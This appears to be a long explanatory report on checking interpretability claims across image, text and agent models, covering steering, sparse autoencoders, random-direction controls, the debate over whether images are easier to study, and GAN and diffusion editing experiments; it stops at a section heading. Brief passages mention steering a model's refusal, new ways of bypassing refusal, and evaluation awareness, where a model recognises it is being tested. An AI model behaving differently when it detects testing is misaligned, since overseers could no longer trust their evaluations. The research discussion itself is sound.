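# Does a model's output modality limit which interpretability claims can be checked?

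## What an internal intervention is and what it takes to check a claim about it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, its weights. Training sets these numbers automatically, and nobody writes down the resulting rules, so researchers have to work them out afterwards. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this work as reverse engineering, in which researchers take the network apart, guess what each part does, and then test the guess. They add that researchers have too often treated their guesses as conclusions.

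Researchers usually test a claim about a model's internals with an internal intervention, in which they deliberately change something inside the model and observe what happens to the output. What they can observe depends on the model's output modality, which is the form of its output (images, text or actions). Suppose an image generator draws a bedroom with a lamp, a language model writes a paragraph about the sea, and an agent, which is a language model that can operate software, sends an email to a customer. In each case, a researcher believes they have found the part of the model responsible and wants to show it.

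### Activations, features and probes

A network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. The activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the language models in Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), has 32 layers and passes 4,096 numbers from each layer to the next for each word or piece of a word.

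Sometimes one of those numbers stands for something a person would recognise. In *Local Relighting of Real Scenes*, Cui, Jahanian and colleagues (2022) found a single channel that controls lamplight in a generator of bedroom pictures. They marked some of the lit pixels in one image and picked the channel with the most influence on them. More often, a single unit responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many activations. A feature is a unit or direction that someone has labelled with a concept, and the label is a hypothesis about what it stands for.

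A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that searches for such directions without anyone naming the concepts beforehand. It rewrites a list of activations $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{h} = b + Dz$$

$D$ holds the dictionary, one direction per entry. The numbers in $z$ give the strength of each entry, and most of them are zero; $b$ is a constant. Training rewards the SAE for keeping $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ and for using few entries. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that neither reward guarantees entries that match human concepts. Replacing $h$ with $\hat{h}$ also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a 16-million-entry dictionary. The model then predicted text only as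 well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

To train a probe, the researcher first chooses a concept, then collects examples with and without it and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to generate hypotheses and would use interventions to confirm them.

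### Ablation and steering

Ablation sets a unit or feature to zero, or to some neutral value. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ its strength; a negative $\alpha$ pushes the opposite way. Contrastive activation addition, a common way to compute $v$, takes pairs of examples that differ in the behaviour of interest, such as a flattering answer and a frank one, subtracts the activations of the second from those of the first, and averages the differences. A researcher who edits an SAE entry should add only the change, $D(z' - z)$, to the original activations, because replacing them with the whole reconstruction would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error.

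Cui and colleagues ran their generator twice from the same random starting numbers, once unchanged and once with the lamp channel set to a new value. This produced two pictures of the same bedroom under different light. Two runs that differ only in the intervention form a counterfactual pair, and most measurements in this field rely on such pairs.

### The effect as a formula

The effect of an intervention is the average readout with the activation changed, minus the average readout without the change:

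$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R\left(y_i^{\text{changed}}\right) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R\left(y_i^{\text{unchanged}}\right)$$

The index $i$ runs over $n$ cases, which may be random starting points, prompts or tasks, and $y_i$ is the model's output in case $i$. The readout $R$ turns an output into a score. It can be a person, a classifier, a program or a judge model, which is a language model that grades outputs in place of a person. For the paragraph about the sea, $R$ might be a judge model's mark from 0 to 4. For the email, it might be 1 if the mail server logged a message and 0 otherwise. If a lamp detector finds a lit lamp in 20 of 100 bedrooms before the change and in 85 of the same 100 after it, the effect is 0.65. Researchers who study image generators call this quantity the average causal effect.

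The average matters because a single pair tests only one case, and the channel may light this lamp but no other. The choice of $R$ matters just as much, because a different readout of the same outputs can give a different effect. For agents, a rollout is one complete run in an environment and has many steps. When the intervention makes the agent send a different message, the agent receives a different reply, so later steps differ both because of the intervention and because the environment has changed. The formula still applies if $y_i$ stands for the whole rollout.

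### Why researchers compare with random directions

Suppose pushing a model's activations towards the sea raises the judge's scores. Any large enough push, in any direction, disturbs the model and might lead it to produce output about the sea, or gibberish that the judge scores generously. The standard control is to repeat the experiment with pushes of the same size in random directions. If these raise the scores as much, the increase can't be attributed to the chosen direction.

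Random directions work well as controls because, in a space of thousands of dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to any particular direction. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) drew them from a normal distribution and scaled them to unit length. Their cosine with the tested direction, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, was within about 0.02 of zero. Raj compared tested and random directions at 109 settings across four models and seven behaviours. The tested directions shifted the probability of the targeted answer by 0.124 on average, and random ones of equal size shifted it by about 0.001. For ablation, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses a control that removes randomly chosen other features until their combined contribution is as large as that of the features under test, which separates the effect of removing those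 particular features from the effect of removing that much in total.

Random directions are not always a clean control. Some of the larger models in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) drifted noticeably towards English under random pushes, so an effect has to stand out from the drift that random pushes cause. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) object that two pushes of equal length can disrupt a model by very different amounts. They matched their directions by how far each one shifted the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts. In their main test, on steering a model away from flattery, random directions alone produced 26.5% of the observed effect, and directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the tested one produced 73%. A larger effect than random directions produce therefore shows that direction matters, but not that the researcher has found the one right direction.

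### Five kinds of claim

An effect that remains under this control supports a modest claim, and researchers often want to make a larger one. The five kinds of claim below are this report's own classification.

| Claim | Lamp in a picture | Topic in a text | Email from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effect**: the output changes as predicted | The lamp lights up | The paragraph turns to the sea | The agent no longer sends the email |
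| **Specificity**: little else changes | Bed, walls and other lamps stay as they were | Grammar and facts hold up | The agent still does the rest of its work |
| **Absence**: the model can no longer do something | No request yields a lit lamp | No prompt yields a text about the sea | The agent cannot send such an email by any route |
| **Mechanism**: the model normally uses this component for this purpose | The generator lights lamps through this channel | The model uses this feature when it writes about the sea unprompted by any edit | The usual decision to send runs through this feature |
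| **Disposition**: behaviour changes in untested situations too | Lamps light up in kinds of room nobody tried | The change holds in letters, poems and other languages | The agent holds back with new recipients and new tools |

The formula and the random control deal with the first row. To check specificity, the researcher needs a further readout for each thing that should not change. (Some authors call an effect "specific" when it depends on the tested direction, which the random control checks. Here the word means that the intervention changes only what it was meant to change.) When Cui and colleagues turned the lamp channel down instead of up, an unrealistic dark patch often appeared over the lamp. When they turned it up across the whole picture, a second lamp also brightened, until they confined the change to one region. Such unintended changes are called collateral effects, and they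 can be much harder to notice in text. Raj chose steering strengths that lowered scores by at most three percentage points on three standard tests of knowledge and common sense, then ran other tests. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10.24 points on average, although only 14 of the 56 settings individually showed a clear fall.

A claim of absence covers every input, including untested ones. Claims about features are harder still to check. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe how an SAE may split one concept across several entries, or let a narrow entry take over part of a broader one's role. An inactive "lamp" entry therefore doesn't prove that the information about lamps is gone. Ablation can also mislead, because a component that matters in normal operation can look dispensable if another component takes over when it is removed.

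A successful intervention is most likely to mislead about mechanism, as a small example from Lamsiyah and colleagues shows. Suppose a model has three activations, and its output is the sum of the second and third. Input A produces $(2, 0, 1)$ and an output of 1, while input B produces $(0, 0, 0)$ and an output of 0. The first activation differs between the inputs, but nothing later reads it. The second can affect the output but is normally idle, so the difference in output comes entirely from the third. A researcher then replaces B's component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ with A's. B's activations become $(1, 1, 0)$ and its output rises to 1, the same as A's. The edit produced this output by carrying a signal from the first activation into the second, while the third stayed at 0.

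Something similar may happen in real models. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested two steering vectors that worked well, one for turning verbs into the past tense and one for translating into Spanish. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the change in activations that occurs when the model does the task from proper examples. When shrunk to the size of that change, they had almost no effect. The paper also describes an experiment that provides better evidence. The researchers trained a model to track a position through a series of moves, edited its internal record of the current position without changing the written text, and checked the next step. In two versions of the task, the model continued from the edited position in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they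 changed the upcoming move, the model's answer changed to match.

Such tests are demanding, and researchers often claim more than they have tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to bad experiments. Their example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request. Researchers can use a probe to show that refusal is readable from a layer, and steering to show that a change there alters refusal on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that they have found the model's refusal mechanism, or that the change will hold against a new way of bypassing refusal.

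The last gap is between an effect and a disposition. Raj measured most effects on questions with two possible answers, then let the models write freely and had a judge model score the results from 0 to 4. The flattery score was 2.29 without steering, 1.35 when steered down and 2.77 when steered up. The score for invented facts rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 when steered in either direction. Luo and colleagues tested their anti-flattery directions by asking two models about facts on which the user was sometimes wrong and sometimes right. The steered models did better on all four measures when the user was wrong, but worse on three of the four when the user was right, which looks more like a tendency to contradict the user than to follow the facts. A model might also recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this would make the test itself an unusual situation.

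### What a person sees and what a program scores

For which of the five claims does it matter whether the model produces images, text or actions? Here, "easy to check" can mean that a person can see at a glance that something has changed, or that a program can measure the change.

A person will notice a dark patch over a lamp even if they weren't looking for one. A program measures only what it was written to measure, but it can check thousands of pictures, and with the right reference it can be exact. Cui and colleagues took 306 photographs of real rooms from a tripod, with different lamps switched on, so that a program could compare an edited photograph with the real one pixel by pixel. For the email, the mail log shows whether the agent sent it, so nobody has to look, but judging whether it was reasonable to send means reading the message and what led up to it.

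A person or a judge model has to read the text, and the two do not always agree. In Luo and colleagues' test of free writing, three human raters agreed almost perfectly, but the judge model scored 0.562 against their ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers had set a minimum of 0.80.

People who watch a model respond can also be satisfied too soon. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight researchers and engineers a tool for turning features up and down in an image classifier, and watched them look for the cause of two kinds of mistake. Six of the eight based their trust mainly on the model responses they saw. All eight corrected both kinds of mistake, though some had not worked out what was going wrong or which feature was responsible.

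## The dispute over whether images are easier to check than text

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued at the end of 2024 that interpretability researchers should mostly study image networks, and that the field's focus on language models was a mistake. His argument came from a project with David Lorell about what concepts very different minds would form if they learned from the same world.

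Wentworth and Lorell's usual example is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules quickly magnify any uncertainty about their motion, until only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume are useful for prediction. A human and an alien would both end up with these quantities, however their minds work. Wentworth and Lorell call their mathematical description of such summaries "natural latents", and they hope to find similar summaries for trees or people inside neural networks.

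### Pixels, words and physical things

For this purpose, Wentworth wants the network's raw data to be as close to the physical world as possible. A statistical link between "human" and "dog" inside a language model describes how people use the two words, and what it implies about actual humans and dogs is a separate, complicated question. In an image generator, a researcher has to work up from simpler visual patterns, and so learns something about what makes up a dog before finding any link between dogs and humans, such as where dogs tend to stand in relation to people.

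Wentworth also worries that findings about text will quickly become outdated. The words of a model that reasons at length before it answers relate to their real-world effects differently from the words of a model that just continues a passage. These worries are more about what a confirmed finding means than about how researchers confirm it.

Pictures, like text, are distinct from the physical world, so a researcher who finds a link between two things in an image generator may have learned only about its training pictures. One generator always added a salad to its pictures of women because the two had occurred together in its training data.

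Wentworth's critics think text is the better starting point. A photograph is a grid of coloured dots that shows a three-dimensional scene from one angle and in one light, and a researcher has to convert those dots into objects before the word "chair" applies. In text that conversion is already done, so a claim about a language model's internals starts out in the terms a person would use to check it. Wentworth replies that this conversion is what researchers need to understand if they want to connect what is inside a network to what is outside it. Another argument for images is that the simplest human concepts are mostly nouns, which a language model often receives as ready-made units, so finding them inside the model is not much of a discovery.

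*Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024) calls for more work on images but describes a difficulty that supports those who doubt images are easier to check. A yellow patch on a goldfinch might represent "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". Language models have a fixed dictionary of about 50,000 entries, and vision models have nothing comparable. If an intervention turned the patch grey, anyone could see the change, but that one picture wouldn't be enough to tell which of the five labels fit the feature.

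In experiments, Joseph used an image classifier that assigns each picture to one of 1,000 categories, and applied its final classification step to each small square of a picture separately. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the squares over the cat were labeled "cat" and those over the toilet "toilet", although training had required only one label for the whole picture. A person can check such results and spot errors by looking at where the labels fall. For example, the middle of a green apple was labeled "bagel".

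In another experiment, Joseph replaced the output of a single component, and the classifier's answer changed from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". The input was a picture, but the output was an entry from a fixed list, which a program can check as easily as a one-word answer from a language model. The two sides often argue about images as training data, but a network that learns from images doesn't necessarily produce them, and an image classifier does not.

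### Do the features in a language model stand for things or for words?

If a language model's features already represented things rather than words, there would be less reason to share Wentworth's preference for pixels. The programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog a finding by the AI company Anthropic that one feature was active over the eyes of a face drawn in keyboard characters, and also for eyes in drawing code and in prose in various languages. This feature does not depend on one particular word, but the researchers tested it only on text.

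*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes a test with actual pictures. The researchers connected a vision model, CLIP, to a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, and trained only a linear map between them, keeping both models' weights fixed. The pictures therefore had to reach the language model in a form it could already use. In the language model's middle-to-late layers, the picture representations came to match features it uses for text. This is better evidence that the two kinds of network share structure, but CLIP had learned from captioned pictures, so language had shaped it too.

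Another objection to Wentworth is that most of the questions researchers ask probably have much the same answers whether a network learned from photographs or from web pages. These questions include why networks develop separate modules, how they correct errors in their own activations, and how they learn from examples in a prompt. These critics would not trust results from a wholly invented domain, because a network might work differently there, but photographs and web text both reflect the structure of the real world. They also said in 2024 that interpretability was far from being able to tell whether an AI would kill people, so a closer link to the physical world would not yet help much. Wentworth agreed that this goal was far off, but said it looked so far off because of the focus on language models.

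### Outputs with a known correct answer

Another argument for images, raised in response to Joseph's proposal, does not rely on natural latents. Image generators are small for what they can do, so there is less to explain. The image generator SDXL-Turbo, described in Goodfire's *painting with concepts*, has 3.5 billion parameters, less than half as many as Llama 3.1 8B, which is itself a small language model. However, a smaller network may not be easier to explain. Some researchers report that more techniques work on larger language models, perhaps because these organise information more cleanly, while others would bet that larger models are harder to interpret.

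The more important advantage is that researchers sometimes know exactly what an image network should produce. An image autoencoder compresses a picture and rebuilds it, so the ideal output is the original picture. Other networks store a single three-dimensional scene in their weights and, given coordinates, return what is at that point. A researcher can build the scene in 3D modelling software, train the network on pictures of it, and compare the network's output at any point with the software's record of the scene.

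A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and nobody knows what the ideal probabilities are. Researchers usually measure its average loss, which is high when it gave low probability to the words that actually came next. This loss has two parts:

$$\text{average loss} = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $p$ stands for the true probabilities and $q$ for the model's. $H(p)$ is the uncertainty in the text itself, which even a perfect model could not remove, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ is the extra loss from the model's errors. Researchers can measure only the total. A loss of 1.2 bits per word might come from a perfect model and text with 1.2 bits of uncertainty, or from a flawed model and text with 1.0 bits. If ablating a component makes "dog" five percentage points less likely, a researcher can say that a decrease makes sense, but not whether a decrease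 of three points would have been more accurate.

The argument is sound for autoencoders and scene networks, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to. A generator prompted with "a bedroom with a lamp" has no single correct picture to match. Most claims about internals also concern the output after an intervention, so checking them requires a second correct answer. With a scene network, a researcher could delete a chair in the modelling software and compare the result with the network's output when the supposed chair feature is set to zero. The photographs of real rooms in the lamp experiment served a similar purpose.

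Some text tasks also have exact answers. When Shih, Winnicki and Darve edited a model's internal record of a position, the rules of the task determined the correct next step. Researchers can also build text autoencoders, as the argument's proponent conceded. The remaining advantage of images is practical. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, already contains an autoencoder, so researchers can study a case with known answers without building a special network.

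### Whether text seems clearer than it is

The same proponent suspected that language misleads researchers because it looks easy to understand. Researchers often start with a named concept, such as the indirect object of a sentence, and look for the part of the model that handles it. When they inspect the features an SAE has found, they tend to call a feature interpretable if it matches a familiar idea. A language model may also rely on useful distinctions that people have no word for. Researchers who look only for named concepts will either miss these distinctions or mistake them for failures of their methods.

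Viewers often notice far more structure in a picture than they can name, such as a particular way that light falls on cloth. The lack of names makes it harder to mistake a good label for an explanation. Joseph took this further, suggesting that modalities other than language may be the more general case for interpretability, much as abstract algebra is more general than algebra. Language already divides the world into units that suit people, while a network trained on other data may divide it differently. Joseph presented this as an intuition that still needed a formal argument.

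The suspicion is plausible, but it is also a reason to be cautious about images. People are extremely good at making sense of two-dimensional pictures, which may be much of why image interpretability looks easy. A viewer who recognises a dog's ear may be at least as likely to overrate an explanation as a reader who recognises a familiar word. Neither side compared how often each kind of label fails when researchers test it.

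### Whether the methods work at all

In 2024, some critics saw little point in choosing between modalities because they thought interpretability research that reverse-engineers networks had not yet done anything useful in any of them. One compared the call for more work on images to a call for studying how to build fusion power plants outside the United States, which may be needed one day, although the main obstacle is getting fusion to work anywhere. These critics accepted some work on other modalities as a hedge. They wanted evidence that interpretability could solve a specific problem better than existing methods, at least in a test setting, and they doubted that a method that did this for text would fail for images.

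Supporters of work on images replied that the technical differences matter. In a typical language model, each word can draw information only from earlier words, which gives the researcher an order to follow. In a typical vision model, every part of the picture can draw on every other part, so the direction of information flow can be unclear. Joseph expected diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over many steps, to require a larger conceptual leap.

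Later work suggests that at least one method carries over better than this might imply. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues trained SAEs, which had already worked on language models, on four blocks of a diffusion model. According to the project's page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, the features affected the generated picture and also worked in a related multi-step model without further training. The result supports the critics' view that methods transfer. It also partly meets their demand for evidence, since the features could be used to edit pictures, although this does not show that interpretability can find or remove dangerous behaviour.

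### Wentworth and Lorell's image editor

Wentworth and Lorell had already tried to test their theory on pictures. In late 2023 and early 2024 they spent three to four months trying to turn a standard image generator into an editor. A user would edit an image by changing natural latents inside the network. If these matched human concepts, the edit would feel like changing a thing in the scene. They wanted edits as specific as moving one person's head. At each step they took the easiest and crudest option, hoping that it would work or that its failure would teach them something. It did not work very well, and by their own account it gave them little useful feedback. Wentworth later called the project "a pretty major mistake".

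Because the output was visible, they could tell that the edits fell short. But a bad edit has many possible causes. The theory may pick out the wrong variables, a shortcut may have estimated them badly, or the generator may store heads in some other form. After taking shortcuts at every step, they would have had trouble telling which cause was responsible, and looking at more pictures would probably not have helped.

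Even though they could see the output, whether it counted as a success also depended on their standard. Wentworth had earlier tried something similar on a small network trained on handwritten digits and thought it had worked quite well. Wentworth said the later project succeeded to about the same degree, but the bar was much higher. In the first attempt, any natural-looking movement of anything had been enough.

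The project is also weak evidence against the claim that images are easier to check than text. It was one hurried attempt, Wentworth gave no success rate for it, and the pair made no matching attempt on text. Goodfire, an interpretability company, later released Paint With Ember, a public image editor that works through SAE features inside SDXL-Turbo, so editors of this general kind are possible. But Wentworth and Lorell wanted to learn whether other minds would form the same concepts, and these editors show only that changing certain features changes the picture.

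At the end of 2025, Wentworth and Lorell still named images or video as the ideal data, but they had changed their approach. A year earlier, Wentworth had held that researchers could say almost nothing useful about a network's representations until they had described the patterns in its environment. One of the two routes in the newer plan reverses that order. Researchers would train several networks of different designs on data from the physical world, look for ways of storing information that recur across them, and use these to learn which patterns the world contains. They would check their findings by whether the networks agree, and nobody would need to judge an edited picture. Wentworth and Lorell described this route as wide open.

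### What experiments could settle

Much of the disagreement is about research priorities, which no single experiment can settle. Four points are matters of fact:

- **Finding the cause of a failure.** If visible output is a real advantage, researchers who see a bad edit should often be able to work out what went wrong and fix it. Wentworth and Lorell could not, but they had taken many shortcuts.
- **Correct answers after an intervention.** Exact references exist for some image networks and some text tasks. How often they exist for the edited output, in ordinary models, decides how far the known-answer argument reaches.
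- **Misleading labels.** If text really does seem clearer than it is, convincing labels should fail more often under intervention in language models than in image generators.
- **Transfer between modalities.** If the critics are right that the domain matters little, a method should support the same kinds of claim, about as reliably, whether the model produces pictures, text or actions.

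## Adding and removing objects in image generators

Researchers removed objects from generated pictures by intervening on a model's internals years before they had SAEs. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) set the pattern that most later checks follow. It studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture while a second network learns to tell its pictures from photographs. Each generator drew one kind of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms. The researchers asked whether a generator has parts that correspond to trees or doors, and whether those parts cause the trees and doors to appear.

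### Matching units to objects

A layer in the middle of such a generator has 512 units, and each unit produces a coarse grid of numbers that covers the picture. Bau and colleagues enlarged this grid to the size of the picture and marked every point where the number was above a threshold. They also ran a segmentation network, a separate program that assigns each pixel to an object such as a table or a wall. A unit's match with tables is the overlap between the marked area $A$ and the table area $S$, with both areas added up over many pictures:

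$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap S|}{|A \cup S|}$$

The overlap is 1 if the areas coincide and 0 if they don't overlap at all. One unit in a generator of dining rooms reached 0.34 for tables across 1,000 pictures. If the two areas are the same size, about half of each lies inside the other at that score, so the unit marks tables only roughly. But it marked tables of different colours, materials and shapes, seen from different angles, which suggests that it responds to more than a colour or a texture. It was one of 31 units, out of 512 in that layer, that matched tables or parts of tables. In a generator of living rooms, 65 units matched sofas.

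As with a probe, a high overlap doesn't show that the later layers use the unit to draw tables.

### Forcing units off and on

To test for a cause, Bau and colleagues ablated groups of units or inserted them, which means setting them to the average value that they have where the object is present. The average causal effect of a group $U$ on an object $c$ compares the two resulting pictures:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}\left[s_c(x_{\text{on}})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[s_c(x_{\text{off}})\right]$$

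Here $s_c$ is the share of pixels that the segmentation network labels as the object, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures and locations. The original picture does not appear in the formula. Suppose trees cover 12% of the pixels in unedited pictures, 30% with the units forced on and 3% with them forced off. The difference is 27 percentage points, 18 from insertion and 9 from ablation. The researchers then divided this difference by the object's usual share, here 12%, to compare rare objects with common ones.

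Objects tend to depend on more than one unit, and there are more than $10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, too many to test one by one. The researchers therefore gave every unit a setting from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (force it completely). They optimised all the settings together to increase the causal effect, with a penalty for raising too many, and kept the 20 units with the highest settings.

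Trees dwindled in pictures of churches as the researchers switched off more of the tree units, while the buildings remained. The same units worked from picture to picture. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units removed most of the people, and switching off other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains and windows. Tables and chairs only became smaller and sparser. Windows were also hard to remove from bedrooms, and in some scenes a similar-looking object, such as a painting, replaced the window. Bau and colleagues suggest that some objects are nearly obligatory in the scenes a generator produces, such as chairs in a conference room or a window in a bedroom. Another possibility is that these objects depend on more than 20 units, and the remaining ones can still draw them.

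To add doors to church scenes, the researchers forced on 20 door units at a single point of the grid, using the same values every time. At most points no door appeared, and they could not produce one in the sky or on a tree. On a building, especially near a window or brickwork, a door could appear, and its size, material and angle suited the wall. When the researchers followed the change through the later layers, it had a smaller effect near trees and sky than on buildings. Activating the door units is therefore not enough to produce a door, because later layers determine whether one appears and what it looks like. The researchers did not find out how those layers suppress the signal.

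### What the segmentation network counted and what people saw

The figures for trees, windows and doors come from the segmentation network, which distinguishes 336 classes of object. The same network also labelled the units and guided the choice of the 20 to switch off, so any systematic mistake it makes could affect both the choice and the score. Readers can look at the published example pictures, but no panel of people counted how often trees disappeared.

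To compare the segmentation method with human judgement, Bau and colleagues asked paid online workers to describe what each of 512 units in a living-room generator marks. For 201 units, at least half of the answers used the same word. The segmentation method gave 154 of these units a confident label, and most workers in a second round accepted the label for 149 of them. The method had no label for a unit that marks the white bars above and below a widescreen picture, which people recognised easily. People could also be wrong about a unit. One marked mostly sofas in the 20 pictures that the workers saw, but mostly ceilings across 1,000 pictures.

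Distorted pictures are a bigger problem for interventions. In bedroom images from an older GAN, the segmentation network labelled some areas as sky, ground or buildings. An ablation can also distort a picture, so the count of tree pixels might fall because the trees have gone or because the segmentation network no longer recognises them.

People did judge one of the interventions. The researchers looked at the ten pictures that activated each unit most, and in about ten minutes picked out 20 units that seemed to cause visible flaws. Switching these units off lowered the Fréchet inception distance from 43.16 to 27.14, which means the statistics of the pictures moved closer to those of real photographs. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Online workers preferred the repaired picture to the original in 72.4% of judgements, compared with 49.9% when random units were switched off,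 which is about chance. This is better evidence than the tree counts because it has a random control and two very different measures both showed improvement. However, the test used pictures that strongly activated the faulty units, so the improvement in a typical picture is probably smaller.

### The lamp that dims while the wall stays bright

A blog post, *Turning off lights with model editing*, retells a story David Bau sometimes tells in talks. Bau's group wanted a picture of an ordinary bedroom with its lamps off but could not get one from a text-to-image generator, perhaps because captions rarely mention that a lamp is off. In a GAN that generates bedrooms, they found a unit that controls lamp brightness and turned it down. The lamps dimmed, but the light they had cast on the wall stayed. In rooms with two lamps, both dimmed together. The group also found about 20 units that control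 subtler lighting effects, so the light on the wall may depend on some of them.

Anyone who has used a lamp can spot both faults without a measurement or a reference picture. A program that checked only for lit lamps would have counted the edit as a success. The example is weaker evidence that editing works where prompting fails, because the two attempts used different models and the GAN takes no text.

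The published experiment makes the light on the wall more puzzling. To pick their lamp channel from 5,120 candidates, Cui and colleagues marked lit pixels on a wall rather than on the lamp, because they wanted a unit that controls how light spreads through a room. The five highest-ranking units each controlled something slightly different, such as reflections, the size of the lampshade or the angle of the light, so "the light" in these pictures does not correspond to a single unit. The unit in Bau's story may not be the one they finally used.

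The unit exists only inside the generator, so a researcher who wants to edit a photograph this way must first get the generator to reproduce it. Comparing the edited reproduction with Cui and colleagues' photographs of real rooms therefore mixes the error of the reproduction with the error of the edit. The reproductions were poor and often lost the lamp. They instead trained a separate network on the GAN's before-and-after pairs. Its pictures came closer to the real photographs, with a mean squared error of 0.084, against 0.115 and 0.153 for two ways of editing a reproduction. Cui and colleagues scored only edits that switched lamps on, because a room with every light off would be pitch black. The edit in Bau's story dims a lamp in an invented room, so it has no exact reference.

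### The same noise, with and without the intervention

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise. If a researcher ran the same prompt twice with different starting noise, almost everything in the picture would differ, from the camera angle to the furniture. But if the researcher generates one image with the intervention and one without, using the same prompt, noise and settings, then the intervention caused every changed pixel. A program can then measure side effects across the whole picture without a list of things to look for.

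The program can't distinguish which of those changes should have happened. Removing a lamp should also remove its light from the wall, but a score that rewards an unchanged background would count this as damage.

Surkov and colleagues used such pairs to test the features they had found in SDXL Turbo with SAEs. They inspected the pairs by hand and kept 296 in which the right objects were present and correctly outlined. In one pair, the prompts describe a bunny with big eyes and a pig with big eyes, and both runs start from the same noise. The researchers added the features most characteristic of the pig to the bunny run and subtracted those most characteristic of the bunny. Programs then scored the edits. CLIP measured how well the result fitted the pig prompt, and LPIPS, which approximates how different two pictures look to a person, measured how far the result was from the original bunny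 picture.

For a given amount of change, edits using SAE features matched the new prompt better than edits using single units in eight of nine categories, the exception being object deletion. They also did better than transferring the raw activations, although that method was highly effective too. A common failure in deletion was that the object moved to another spot instead of disappearing. A viewer can see this at once, but a score that covered only the object's original location would not detect it.

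How much else in the picture changes depends on where in the network the researcher intervenes. Intervening on features in two of the later blocks mainly changed the area where those features were active. Intervening on features in an earlier block, which sets the composition, also changed much of the rest of the picture. In a fourth block, most interventions had effects so subtle that Surkov and colleagues found them hard to describe.

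### Scoring the target and the background separately

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger set of edits. They trained 150 SAEs on two diffusion models and used the 30 from a middle layer for steering. Their 1,000 cases pair each of 100 target descriptions, such as "red dress", with ten scenes. In half of the scenes, the prompt doesn't specify a colour, and in the other half it specifies something that conflicts with the target, such as a green dress.

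To find a feature for "red dress", the researchers collected the 64 image patches on which each feature was most active. They used SigLIP 2, a network that compares pictures with text, to find the feature whose patches best matched the description. The search worked better when they first subtracted "dress" from "red dress" to emphasise redness. They added the chosen feature's direction to the activations inside the outline of the dress and kept the prompt, noise and settings fixed. The target score is the increase in SigLIP 2's similarity between that part of the picture and the words "red dress". The background score is the LPIPS distance outside the outline.

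They compared this with a stronger baseline that had access to the goal. For the baseline, they also ran the generator on a prompt that asked for the red dress, and used the difference in activations between the two runs as the steering direction. In three generators, the best SAEs achieved 86%, 78% and 86% of the baseline's gain with a single feature. The averages over all SAEs were 79%, 69% and 82%.

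The actual scores for the first generator, SANA-Sprint, show what this cost:

| Method | Gain in target score | Change in background |
|---|---|---|
| Best single feature | 0.033 | 0.166 |
| Baseline with access to the goal | 0.039 | 0.147 |
| New prompt, no intervention | 0.038 | 0.393 |

The new prompt produced the red dress but also changed much of the scene, which is a good reason to edit activations when the rest of the picture matters. The single feature achieved less than the baseline and disturbed the background slightly more. In one example, raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the change in the background without improving the target score, so a researcher who measured only the target would have had no reason to prefer the lower setting.

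The 86% may be too high because SigLIP 2 selected the feature, selected the best of ten strengths for each case, and scored the result. Picking the best of ten noisy scores tends to produce a gain even from a useless direction, and the main results include no random directions to measure that gain. The baseline's strengths were selected the same way, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the problem. If random directions had gained 0.010, for example, the feature's share of the remaining gain would be about 81%.

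Xu and colleagues did use a control in a smaller experiment on suppressing artistic styles. Editing the matching feature stopped a classifier from recognising the style in 53.8% of pictures from one generator and 44.0% from the other, compared with 3.5% and 1.2% when they edited a feature for a different style. But the brushwork or mosaic pattern was still plainly visible in some of the pictures that the classifier no longer assigned to the style.

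### Which claims the pictures settle

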